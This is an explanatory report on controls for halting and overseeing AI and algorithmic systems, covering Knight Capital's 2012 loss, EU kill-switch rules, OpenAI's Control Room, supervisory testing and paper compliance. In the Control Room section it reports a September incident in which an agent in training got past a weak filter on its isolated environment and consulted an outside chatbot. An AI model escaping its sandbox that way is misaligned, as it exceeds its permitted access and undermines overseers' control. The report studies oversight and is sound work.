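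The trouble began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the router's servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each customer order and stopped it from sending more of the smaller orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code without retesting Power Peg. If anyone switched Power Peg on after that, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

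In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody noticed the mistake, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

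From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30, so the firm had almost an hour and a half to find the missed server before the server could do much damage.

When trading began, orders for the new programme switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so they began to malfunction in the same way. In all, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

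Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. The loss didn't necessarily grow at that rate, because it came from the positions Knight ended up with: about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and didn't want, and another $3.15 billion it had sold short. If the loss had grown steadily, a halt after five minutes would have saved the firm about $409 million.

Knight lacked several of the steps needed for a halt. Its main risk monitor produced no automatic alerts, did not display the limits it was supposed to help enforce, and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened, but the account collected trades from several sources, and they could not quickly tell which was responsible. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and technicians had no clear guidance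 on when to disconnect a system from the market. When they returned to the old code, they were in effect using an untested fallback.

Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group had certain strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit and loss limits. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit too, of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average rate, the unwanted positions alone would have passed $2 million within a second.

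Knight had also failed to learn enough from a mistake in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards to that system but did not broadly consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. A review before a restart has to cover both the system that failed and others with similar weaknesses.

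Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). Knight had lost that much about every 70 seconds, on average, so the risk of trading losses already gave brokers a much stronger financial reason to install a working halt than the penalty did.

### What European trading rules require

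The EU's rules on algorithmic trading cover most of the steps that Knight missed. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to "cancel immediately" any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The current text has applied since 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*.

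Article 12 also requires the firm to know which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order. According to an introductory note to the regulation, a firm needs this information to withdraw orders effectively. If the firm can't tell its orders apart, it can only cancel all of them, including those from algorithms that are working properly. The firm therefore needs something like an inventory and a list of owners before it can halt one algorithm.

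The power to cancel unexecuted orders would have done little for Knight by itself, because the router's orders turned into trades almost at once and it kept sending new ones. Other parts of the regulation deal with this problem. Firms must count how many times an algorithmic strategy has run, and the system must switch itself off after a set number of repetitions until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's average rate of loss, a firm would lose about $850,000 in that time.

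The regulation also requires firms to have a policy on when to use the kill functionality, trained staff, and a way to manage the orders and positions that remain after a shutdown. Firms must review and test these arrangements every year. Compliance staff must be able to contact the people who control the kill functionality at all times, so that a firm can still stop a system when the only person who knows how is away.

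A firm whose own systems have frozen can ask the exchange to cancel its unexecuted orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to do this when a member asks and is technically unable to cancel the orders itself. Venues must also be able to act when their order books contain erroneous duplicates.

These rules would be hard to copy directly for other uses of AI. Orders pass through a small number of gateways in a standard format, so a computer can match each one to an algorithm and cancel it. The card bank's AI produces scores, letters and changes to customer files. The bank can't cancel a letter that a customer has already read, and correcting a file may take someone an hour.

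### Stopping in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which contains the "stop" button requirement, covers a much wider range of systems in far less detail. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it in a safe state and to ignore or reverse its output. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. Under another article, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a serious risk must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities.

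The Act does not define a safe state, and what counts as safe varies from one system to another. A car that switched off its automated steering on a motorway would be in danger. UN Regulation No. 157 therefore requires the system to warn the driver before it hands over control. If the driver doesn't respond, the system slows the car to a stop with its hazard lights on.

For the card-scoring model, a safe state might mean that new applications wait in a queue for a loan officer. Whether they do depends on the software around the model. If the application software treats a missing score as zero, stopping the model makes the bank refuse every applicant automatically, which is worse than the fault it was trying to fix. Staff could discover this beforehand by switching off the model in a test environment and submitting a few invented applications.

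The FSB is more flexible, with a range of kill switches from full shutdown to a gradual handover. In its June draft, it gives algorithmic trading as a case where full shutdown can be appropriate. It also suggests that firms set triggers, based on performance or user requests, for moving between forms of human oversight.

The card bank could restrict the model in several ways without stopping it completely. It could let the model approve applicants but send every refusal to a person, which would deal with Tuesday's fault. If it later found that the model was also approving people who couldn't repay, it could have loan officers decide every case and use the score only as advice. A partial halt keeps more of the service running, but it depends on the bank diagnosing the fault correctly. If the staff don't know what is wrong, a complete stop is safer, provided the bank has something to replace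 the model.

### How OpenAI stops one job

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, introduced a system that can halt one job among many sharing the same models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks the company's research work and stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Each job, such as a training experiment or a test of a model, receives an identifier when it starts. The job sends this identifier with every request for output to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and rejects the request if someone has ordered a halt. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that one engine can serve several jobs and one job can use several engines. Because every engine checks the identifier,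 a halted job gets no more output from any of them, while the other jobs continue.

According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), the delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of recent permissions that the engines use to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. It put the check in the engines because they use only a few standard routes, while researchers write the code for individual jobs and change it often. A researcher's faulty code therefore can't disable the halt by accident.

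According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the underlying process may keep running after the model stops producing new output. Cutting off that output is enough to stop an agent from planning its next step. But if the agent has already started an ordinary program that copies files, that program doesn't need the model and could keep copying.

An incident in September shows why a fast switch may matter less than a quick decision to use it. An agent in training got past a weak filter on its isolated environment and consulted an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff were confused about whether to halt it, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. Even with Control Room, the run would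 have lasted almost as long if staff had taken the same time to decide.

OpenAI had already announced a rule that addresses this hesitation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that monitoring tools were designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they had to pause the run immediately. The two limits allow about an hour between detection and a halt order. Control Room adds at most 35 seconds, about 1% of the total.

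The system covers research, and OpenAI has separate means of withdrawing models from its public services. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach, along with monitoring and safety reviews, so the company does not rely on a halt alone. Like narrow permissions for a bank's agents, those restrictions work before anyone decides to stop a job.

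The card bank could use the same design on a small scale by giving each of its language model's four uses a separate login. An administrator could then withdraw one login and leave the other three uses running, whereas with a shared login the bank could only cut off all four together. Separate logins won't help if the model itself is faulty, since the bank would then have to stop all four uses.

### When there is no fallback

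A halt is only practical if someone or something else can do the work. The card bank needs about 14 people just to review its 400 refusals a day. If it stops the model completely, people have to assess all 2,000 daily applications. At 15 minutes each, that takes 500 hours a day and needs about 71 people.

A bank with only 14 reviewers could process about 390 applications a day by hand, so its backlog would grow by roughly 1,600 a day, or about 8,000 in a working week. By Thursday, managers would be questioning whether the model was bad enough to justify keeping it off. Duffus and May say a kill switch "exists only on paper" if managers won't disable a failing system because important work would stop too.

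The bank could reduce the work by bringing back an older model, deciding only urgent cases, or pausing new applications for a few days. It can estimate the drawbacks of each option beforehand. Pausing new applications for three days would annoy customers and lose some business, but it needs no extra staff and may be the most sensible choice for a small lender.

Fallbacks also get worse if nobody uses them. Loan officers who assessed applications by hand may leave, and their replacements may never learn how. An old scorecard may no longer suit the people who apply today. The bank could keep loan officers in practice by sending them 5% of each day's applications. That is 100 applications, or 25 hours of work for about four people. For a low-risk system, this would be a waste of money.

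### When a vendor holds the switch

A bank often depends on a supplier to stop an AI system. If the card bank runs the scoring model on its own computers, it can switch the model off. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the bank can usually stop sending it data. But if the AI is one feature of a larger customer-service program, the bank may have to choose between leaving the AI on and losing the entire program.

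The bank has even less control when the supplier deals with customers directly. A debt collection company might use AI to call people who are behind on their card payments. The bank can ask the company to stop, but the calls continue until the company acts. Duffus and May point out that naming an owner inside the bank achieves little if the contract gives that person no authority over the supplier. Older software contracts typically don't give that authority.

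They suggest that contracts require the vendor to report incidents promptly, warn of changes to the model and pass on complaints that may indicate a problem with the AI. A bank could add a right to order a halt at any hour, with a time limit for the vendor to comply. It should also ask whether the vendor keeps older versions of its model, because the bank can't go back to a version that the vendor hasn't kept.

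A large vendor may refuse these terms, particularly if the bank is small. The bank could then route all the AI's letters and decisions through its own software, which would let it block them without the vendor's help. This won't work if the vendor calls customers from its own phones, so in that case the contract is the main protection.

### Agents that leave work behind

AI agents are harder to halt completely because they can start work that continues after they stop. Suppose the card bank's document agent asks a second agent to search the archives and schedules a program to email reminders to applicants every night. At 11 in the morning, the bank finds that the document agent is asking people for the wrong papers and stops it. The second agent still finishes its search, and at midnight the program emails another 300 people.

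This can happen even with an agent that doesn't resist a halt, and it will matter more as agents run for longer. TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware* reports a 2025 speech by Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, who expected future agents to be long-lived and to interact in the background when nobody is using them. Ho wanted real-time kill switches in the hardware because software safeguards depend on the hardware underneath being trustworthy.

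To find everything an agent has started, a firm needs to record which agent started each piece of work when that work begins. The card bank could attach the document agent's inventory identifier to every task the agent delegates and every program it schedules. An administrator who halted the agent could then search for that identifier and stop those tasks and programs too. The FSB also suggests permissions that the firm can change or withdraw in real time.

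Temporary permissions provide some protection if the records are incomplete. For example, the nightly program might need the document agent's owner to renew its permission each day, and would stop if nobody did. A forgotten renewal would also stop useful work. That hardly matters for reminder emails, but a program that pays customers' bills would need a more dependable arrangement.

A halt can also leave a task half finished. If a bank stops an agent after it has closed a customer's old account but before it opens the new one, the customer has no account. Banks have long had this problem with ordinary payment software, and they often design it so that a transaction takes effect completely or not at all. An agent that sends letters and edits files in several systems may have no such protection, in which case someone has to read its logs and fix the problems by hand.

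### When stopping does harm

OpenAI designed Control Room to fail closed, meaning that it refuses every request if it breaks down. This makes sense for research, where refusing requests mainly causes delay. A payment system that failed closed would decline every customer's card, but letting every payment through instead, which is called failing open, would also let through the fraudulent ones.

A hypothetical bank faces $200,000 of attempted card fraud a day. Its fraud filter normally stops 80% of it, so the bank loses $40,000. A faulty update reduces this to 60%, and the daily loss doubles to $80,000. If the bank switches the filter off and has no replacement, it loses the full $200,000, so it would do better to leave the faulty filter on while staff repair it.

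The result changes if the bank has an older filter that stops 70% of fraud, because switching to it would reduce the daily loss to $60,000. An older filter that stopped only 50% would be worse than the faulty one. The bank therefore needs to know how well its fallback works before deciding whether to halt the faulty filter. It also has to judge whether the fault is likely to get worse, which is often uncertain in the first hour. Fraud losses also don't include some harm, such as genuine payments that the faulty filter blocks.

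In financial markets, suddenly stopping an algorithm can hurt other firms. The algorithm may be gradually selling a large position or offsetting it with trades elsewhere. If someone stops it halfway, the firm still has the position but nothing is managing the risk. The European trading regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions.

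Halts at many firms at once can also disrupt a whole market. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within minutes. A joint report by the SEC and the US futures regulator found that many firms' automated systems had paused when prices moved suddenly. Each pause was a reasonable precaution for the firm, but some of those firms then stopped trading. This left few buyers, and a few shares briefly sold for a penny.

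Banks that share one vendor's model could have a similar problem if they all stopped it on the same day and asked the same agencies for temporary reviewers.

A firm still needs a way to halt its systems, but it should decide beforehand which ones it can stop immediately and which need a gradual handover. The bank can immediately turn off a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but it needs a replacement for the fraud filter running before it turns off the original.

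### How ready are firms?

Information on firms' readiness is poor. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products and advice to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in 2026. Duffus and May, who both work there, report that respondents felt least prepared for reporting AI failures to regulators and for kill switch protocols. About 72% named one or the other.

The 72% figure combines two answers, so it doesn't show how many people chose the kill switch. Someone could also feel less prepared in this area than in others and still be fairly well prepared, so the figure doesn't mean that 72% of banks can't stop their AI. Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in banks feeling unready, though that doesn't make the answers false.

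No financial regulator appears to have published a figure for how many firms can halt a single AI system. The Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey offers only indirect evidence. It found relatively little monitoring after deployment, which suggests that many firms would be slow to detect a fault. It doesn't show how many vendor contracts let firms order a halt.

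## How do supervisors check that the controls work?

To find out whether a control works, a supervisor needs more than the bank's written policy. It needs evidence from outside the team that runs the control. Examiners can read documents, interview staff, check a sample of inventory entries, examine logs or watch a live test.

### From documents to live tests

The table starts with the evidence that a firm can most easily produce on paper alone and ends with the hardest.

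| Evidence | What an examiner might do at the card bank | How a weak control could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Read the procedure for halting the scoring model | Nobody has ever used the procedure |
| Interviews | Ask the head of card lending when she would halt the model and whom she would call | She knows the procedure, but the administrator's login has expired |
| Sampled inventory entries | Compare 20 entries with the systems actually running | Systems missing from the inventory can't appear in the sample |
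| Logs | Check how long loan officers spent on each refusal | The officers kept each file open but didn't read it |
| Live test | Ask staff to halt decisions on new cards, and time them | Staff knew the date and prepared for it |

A small sample can reveal a carelessly kept inventory. If one entry in 10 is wrong, an examiner who checks 20 random entries has about an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake, compared with 41% for five entries. To find missing systems, the examiner could pick 20 payments to software companies and look for each product in the inventory.

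Logs are harder to tidy up than documents because software writes them while people work. Suppose the card bank tells its supervisor that officers spend about 15 minutes carefully reviewing each refusal. If the log shows that they closed most files within 40 seconds, the examiner can tell that the control isn't working as described, regardless of the written policy.

For a live test, the examiner could choose a quiet hour and ask the bank to stop the model from deciding on new card applications while letting it continue to decide on higher credit limits. The examiner would then check that the new applications reached a loan officer. Testing the live system could disrupt service to customers, but it might reveal faults that a copy doesn't have. Regulators already accept some of this risk in cyber security. Under DORA, the most important EU financial firms must let testers attack their live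 systems at least every three years.

The insurance industry has begun to discuss what counts as good evidence that controls work. According to minutes from the NAIC (2026), Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told state regulators in August that an insurer should be able to give an example of a person challenging an AI system's result, changing it or stopping the process. He said a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence if it never leads to a change. For AI agents, he would look for tested permissions, logs that let the company reconstruct what an agent did, and a kill switch that returns the process to a safe state.

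Insurers may be far from meeting that standard. When a commissioner asked whether he was seeing written procedures, Imsirovic said he had learned most of what he knew in conversation and hadn't seen much documentation. The answer he heard most consistently was that a human is in the loop. An examiner given only that answer would not have even what the first row of the table lists. AM Best doesn't collect this information formally, so his impression isn't a measure of the industry.

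### What examiners ask

Several groups of regulators published question lists for examiners in 2026. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate most of the world's securities markets, released its Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets on 25 May. The toolkit is meant to help these regulators supervise the AI that firms use, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026). It also covers firms' dependence on a few AI providers, and IOSCO designed it to complement national frameworks, according to A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026).

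American insurance regulators have been testing a more detailed tool, the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*. It consists of four optional questionnaires, called exhibits. An examiner can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI or only low-risk AI. These sample questions are shortened from version 5.0, which the NAIC prepared for public comment in September.

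| Exhibit | Subject | Sample questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | How much AI the insurer uses | How many AI systems handle claims? How many models directly affect consumers? |
| B | Governance | How often does the board receive reports? Is the person who tests a system independent of its developers? |
| C | Individual high-risk models | What are the model's limitations? When did the company last test it? |
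| D | Data | Does the model use job history, social media or facial analysis, and which vendor supplied the data? |

These questions cover the five controls unevenly. Examiners can use Exhibit A to request a full model inventory, including each model's effect on consumers and on the insurer's finances. Exhibit C has 15 fields for each high-risk model, but none covers the model's owner or how the insurer would stop it. The question most relevant to halting a system is in Exhibit B, on how the insurer assesses the system's reversibility.

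One form of Exhibit B also relies heavily on documentation. For each of 16 topics, such as staff training and consumer complaints, the insurer names a document and page number. An insurer could complete the form by writing good policies, without changing how anyone works.

Under Version 7.0 of the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which the NAIC circulated in November, examiners are to consider whether a human reviewer has real authority to reverse a decision, is qualified to judge the tool, and works within a process that can be shown to be effective, for instance through override rates, according to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026). A low override rate is ambiguous, however. If loan officers overrule 1% of refusals, the other 99% may be correct, or the officers may hardly be reading the files. Planting some wrong refusals among the files each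 month would show whether the officers catch them.

Examiners using version 7.0 also ask for supporting documents, so they don't have to take management's word. The NAIC chose not to adopt the formal standards of evidence that some commenters had proposed. Examiners use its existing handbooks to judge when an answer needs corroboration. The NAIC planned to consider version 7.0 for adoption at its meeting on 14–17 November.

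Twelve states began a pilot of the tool in March and met almost weekly to compare experiences. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it as a separate questionnaire. States could change or add questions, and the NAIC surveyed the insurers involved. According to the NAIC's summary of changes to the *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, feedback from the pilot led to clearer definitions and an explicit request for a model inventory. But the pilot mainly tested the questionnaire. The NAIC's August update described how states had used it but did not report whether the insurers' answers were true or their controls worked.

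In September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published a similar framework for state supervisors, with scoping questions, lists of documents to request and examination procedures, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). A bank that says it uses no AI could still have to hand over its software and vendor inventories, its list of approved tools and its records of recent platform changes, PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* reports. From these records, an examiner could find AI that management didn't know about.

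Alabama's banking department will use this framework in scheduled examinations from 2027, but it told banks that the framework isn't a mandatory checklist and adds no new requirements, according to National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations* (2026).

### What Australian supervisors found

Two Australian regulators have reviewed how firms use AI and published their findings. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, published first. For *Beware the gap* (2024), it collected information on 624 AI uses that 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms were using or developing in December 2023. It then met 12 of the firms. Nearly half of the 23 had no policies that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, and even more had none on telling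 consumers about AI. ASIC warned that some firms were adopting AI faster than they were updating their governance.

All the large banks, insurers and pension trustees that APRA examined in late 2025 were adopting AI, and many were testing or introducing it in areas such as software engineering, claims, loan applications and fraud prevention. Most recognised that APRA's existing standards applied to AI, but few had put the required governance into practice. APRA found that firms tended to treat AI as just another technology and to have weak controls over monitoring, changing and retiring running systems.

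Boards were keen on AI's benefits, particularly productivity and customer experience, but many still lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management about the risks. They relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, which on their own don't let a director tell whether the vendor left something out. They also did not look closely enough at unpredictable behaviour by AI systems or the effect on critical operations.

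Some firms also depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI. Few firms could demonstrate robust contingency plans or had tested how they would replace a critical provider. There was little sign that contracts covered audit rights, model updates or incident reporting, so a firm might not have the right to collect the evidence its supervisor wants.

APRA also found that firms' systems for managing logins and permissions had not adjusted to AI agents, and that AI-assisted programming was straining the checks firms make before releasing new software. Staff used AI tools outside the approved controls. Many firms relied on policies against this, or on detecting it afterwards, instead of blocking the tools.

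Many of the risk and internal audit teams that should catch such problems lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents, automated decisions and code written with AI. They often checked a system only after the firm had deployed it. Few firms monitored their models continuously for bias or declining accuracy. A supervisor that relies on a firm's internal audit report should therefore ask who wrote it and what they could test.

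APRA's letter doesn't include percentages or the number of firms examined, so readers can't tell whether "few" means two firms or five. The firms were also large, and smaller ones may use less AI and have fewer people to check it. APRA and ASIC looked at different groups and asked different questions, so comparing their reviews can't measure progress. Still, both found that firms were adopting AI faster than they were developing governance for it, and APRA found this at firms with more money for controls than almost any others in the country.

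### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that controls can exist mainly on paper. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's impact ratio is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't require them to stop using a tool with a low ratio.

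For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Many of the other employers may not have used the kind of tool the law covers. Employers also have wide discretion to decide whether their tool is covered. One whose recruiters make the final choice might conclude that its software doesn't influence decisions enough to count. An outsider who finds no audit on a website therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law, which is the uncertainty the study's title refers to.

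The audits that employers published were mostly favourable. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers suspected that employers were withholding unfavourable ones. Publishing evidence of discrimination could attract lawsuits, whereas the maximum fine for a first violation is $500, so a lawyer might advise a client that breaking the law was less risky.

Even the published audits were hard to use. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every public audit up to early November 2024. They found 116, but had extensive difficulty identifying and archiving the documents and extracting information from them.

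The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary as republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

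The 17 cases are only potential violations, and the Comptroller's staff faced some of the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. But an agency that mostly checks what employers choose to publish will learn least about those that publish nothing, so it would need other evidence, such as vendors' customer lists or employers' own software inventories. The agency has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

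### Why paper and practice drift apart

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this problem in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because others regard them as proper, whether or not the structures help with the work. A hospital or school without the expected departments and procedures looks irresponsible and may lose funding. But the procedures may interfere with daily work, so the organisation keeps them on paper while staff work much as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. They also observed that such organisations tend to avoid close inspection, which might expose the gap.

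A firm's practice can depart from its policy without anyone intending to deceive. The card bank might adopt a rule that a person reviews every refusal because its supervisor and competitors consider that good practice. Then applications double, the bank hires no more reviewers, and officers start approving the model's refusals in batches. The rule stays in the policy, and the directors still believe that people are reviewing the decisions.

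Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors can make the problem worse. Checking the work itself is expensive and needs expertise, so auditors often check the organisation's own system for controlling the work. The organisation then puts effort into making that system easy to audit. At the card bank, an auditor could confirm in an hour that every refusal has a reviewer's name beside it, but would need weeks to find out whether the refusals were right. If the bank gets credit only for the names, it will put its effort into recording them.

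Power also warned that an audit can reassure people without giving them much information. A board that receives a clean report may ask fewer questions than one that receives no report.

Both accounts are better at explaining why paper compliance happens than at predicting how often. Neither implies that every procedure is without effect, and even one that managers adopted for appearance's sake can affect behaviour.

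### What a paper duty is still good for

Even a duty that a firm meets only on paper gives supervisors a record and a person to question. Because TSB's supplier had given its assurance in writing, the PRA could ask why the bank's chief information officer had accepted it. In New York, the researchers and the Comptroller's staff could count missing audits only because the law required employers to post them.

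A false record is also riskier than no record. If the card bank reports that people review every refusal and its logs show that they don't, the bank has misinformed its supervisor, which is usually more serious than having a weak control. The employee who has to sign the report knows this and may insist on more reviewers first.

Organizations sometimes start to use procedures they adopted only for show. *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), by the sociologist András Tilcsik, describes a government agency in a post-Communist country that formally adopted a new budgeting system but kept allocating money the old way. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people who understood the new system. They believed in it, and as they gained influence the agency began to use it. A single case doesn't establish how common this is, but a bank that hires AI risk specialists to satisfy an examiner might go through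 something similar.

This argument is strongest when someone eventually reads the record. New York's employers had little to fear from their records while the city found only one problem in 32 companies. Examiners can change that by testing a sample. If the card bank knows that an examiner will compare a few entries with the logs each year, but doesn't know which ones, it has a reason to keep all of them accurate.

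### Outside auditors for six AI companies

The same questions now apply to the companies that build the most capable AI models. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

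The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that these controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. They cover cyber security, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An internal team also checks the controls, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

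Trump called the commitments morally binding, but they create no legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors. At first, each auditor may have to agree with its client on what counts as passing, and two auditors could judge the same control differently.

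An auditor could read a company's monitoring policy and confirm that a team exists to follow it. The auditor could instead have a model attempt something forbidden in an isolated environment, without warning the monitoring staff, and time how long they take to notice and stop it. Either approach would fit the accord's wording.

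## Why do different regulators ask for the same controls?

If regulators chose the same controls independently, their agreement is good evidence that the controls are right, but regulators who copied another's list add no evidence of their own. The table gives four possible explanations for the agreement and what we should expect to see if each is true.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
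| The task requires these controls | Regulators who have no contact reach the same list, and leave out a control where the task doesn't need it |
| Regulators copy one another or share authors | Texts share wording and gaps, and are most alike within one field |
| Regulators react to the same incidents | New requirements appear soon after a failure and deal with its cause |
| Regulators write down what large firms already do | Texts match the habits of large firms and demand little that those firms don't do |

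These explanations can all be partly true, and one may fit the inventory while another fits the halt.

### Deriving the list from the ability to halt

Suppose a regulator wants the card bank only to be able to stop its scoring model while everything else keeps running. The other four controls seem to follow. Staff have to tell the model apart from the bank's other systems, so the bank needs an inventory. Someone must have the authority to stop the model, so it needs an owner. The owner has to know what stopping it will affect, which is its scope of impact. And because a halt may cost more than the owner is allowed to spend, someone senior must accept the cost.

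This argument doesn't depend on anything specific to banking, so it should hold in any industry. Machinery is a good test, because factories have used emergency stops for much longer than banks have used AI. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive requires most machines to have an emergency stop.

A worker can stop a press that is about to crush someone's hand without an inventory, because anyone can see which machine to stop. Software systems are harder to tell apart, but the bank still only needs to identify the system when it halts it. OpenAI's Control Room does this with an identifier that each job receives when it starts. The first step therefore justifies requiring some way to identify systems, but not a register with eleven fields.

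The second step doesn't require a single owner. Anyone nearby can press an emergency stop, and the factory would be more dangerous if only one person were allowed to. Some halts don't need a person, such as when automated lane keeping stops a car because the driver hasn't responded. An owner matters more afterwards, when someone has to find the cause and decide whether to restart.

The third step is the hardest to avoid, because somebody has to work out the effects of a halt, either beforehand or at the time. The worker at the press doesn't have to weigh up the consequences because the designer already has. The directive exempts machines on which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. Where several machines work together, their stop controls must also stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. This fits the comparison of the twelve texts, in which scope of impact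 was the only control to appear in every row. The fit is imperfect because regulators mostly ask what harm a system could do if it failed. To decide on a halt, the owner also needs to know what harm stopping the system would do, as with the fraud filter that was worth keeping on despite its fault.

Senior approval is unnecessary when halting a system causes little disruption. The head of card lending does not need the board's permission to switch off a tool that summarises meeting notes. A driver who turns off lane keeping is the one inconvenienced, and the driving regulation does not require senior oversight.

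The derivation therefore works for organisations, such as large banks, with many systems that nobody can see and that are expensive to stop, but it fits a small lender with two models poorly.

Banking regulators started with the inventory, the named owner, the known scope of impact and senior oversight, and most of them still don't ask for the full ability to halt one system. Their first concern was whether models were accurate, and a bank can't test a model that it doesn't know it has. The explanation above also poorly explains their list, because it would have led them to start with the halt.

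### When the regulator knows less than the firm

Regulators may ask for similar controls partly because their tasks are similar. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer asked when it makes sense to regulate how firms manage themselves. If firms are similar, a regulator can tell all of them to install the same equipment. If it can measure the results, it can set a target and let each firm decide how to meet it. When firms differ and the results are hard to measure, neither approach works well. The regulator can then require firms, which know their own operations better, to study their risks, make plans and keep records. US food safety regulators did this in the 1990s, when they told meat processors to identify and monitor the points where contamination could occur.

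Bank supervisors face a similar problem with AI. The card bank's model differs from the next bank's, and a supervisor can't easily see how many good applicants either bank refused. But an official who knows nothing about neural networks can still ask for a list of models, the names of the people responsible and a rating of the risks.

Coglianese and Lazer's theory also implies that regulators will be more specific where they can measure performance, and they are. European trading rules, for example, set a five-second limit for alerts.

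Regulators in several fields may ask for inventories because none of them knows enough to set a safe error rate. That is a sensible reason to ask, but it doesn't show that inventories prevent harm, so the regulators' agreement is weaker evidence that they do.

### The influence of SR 11-7

Many of the financial texts derive from SR 11-7, the model risk letter that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued on 4 April 2011. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks relied on models that badly underestimated the risk of mortgage investments. The letter went beyond the OCC's 2000 advice on validating models to cover the whole life of a model.

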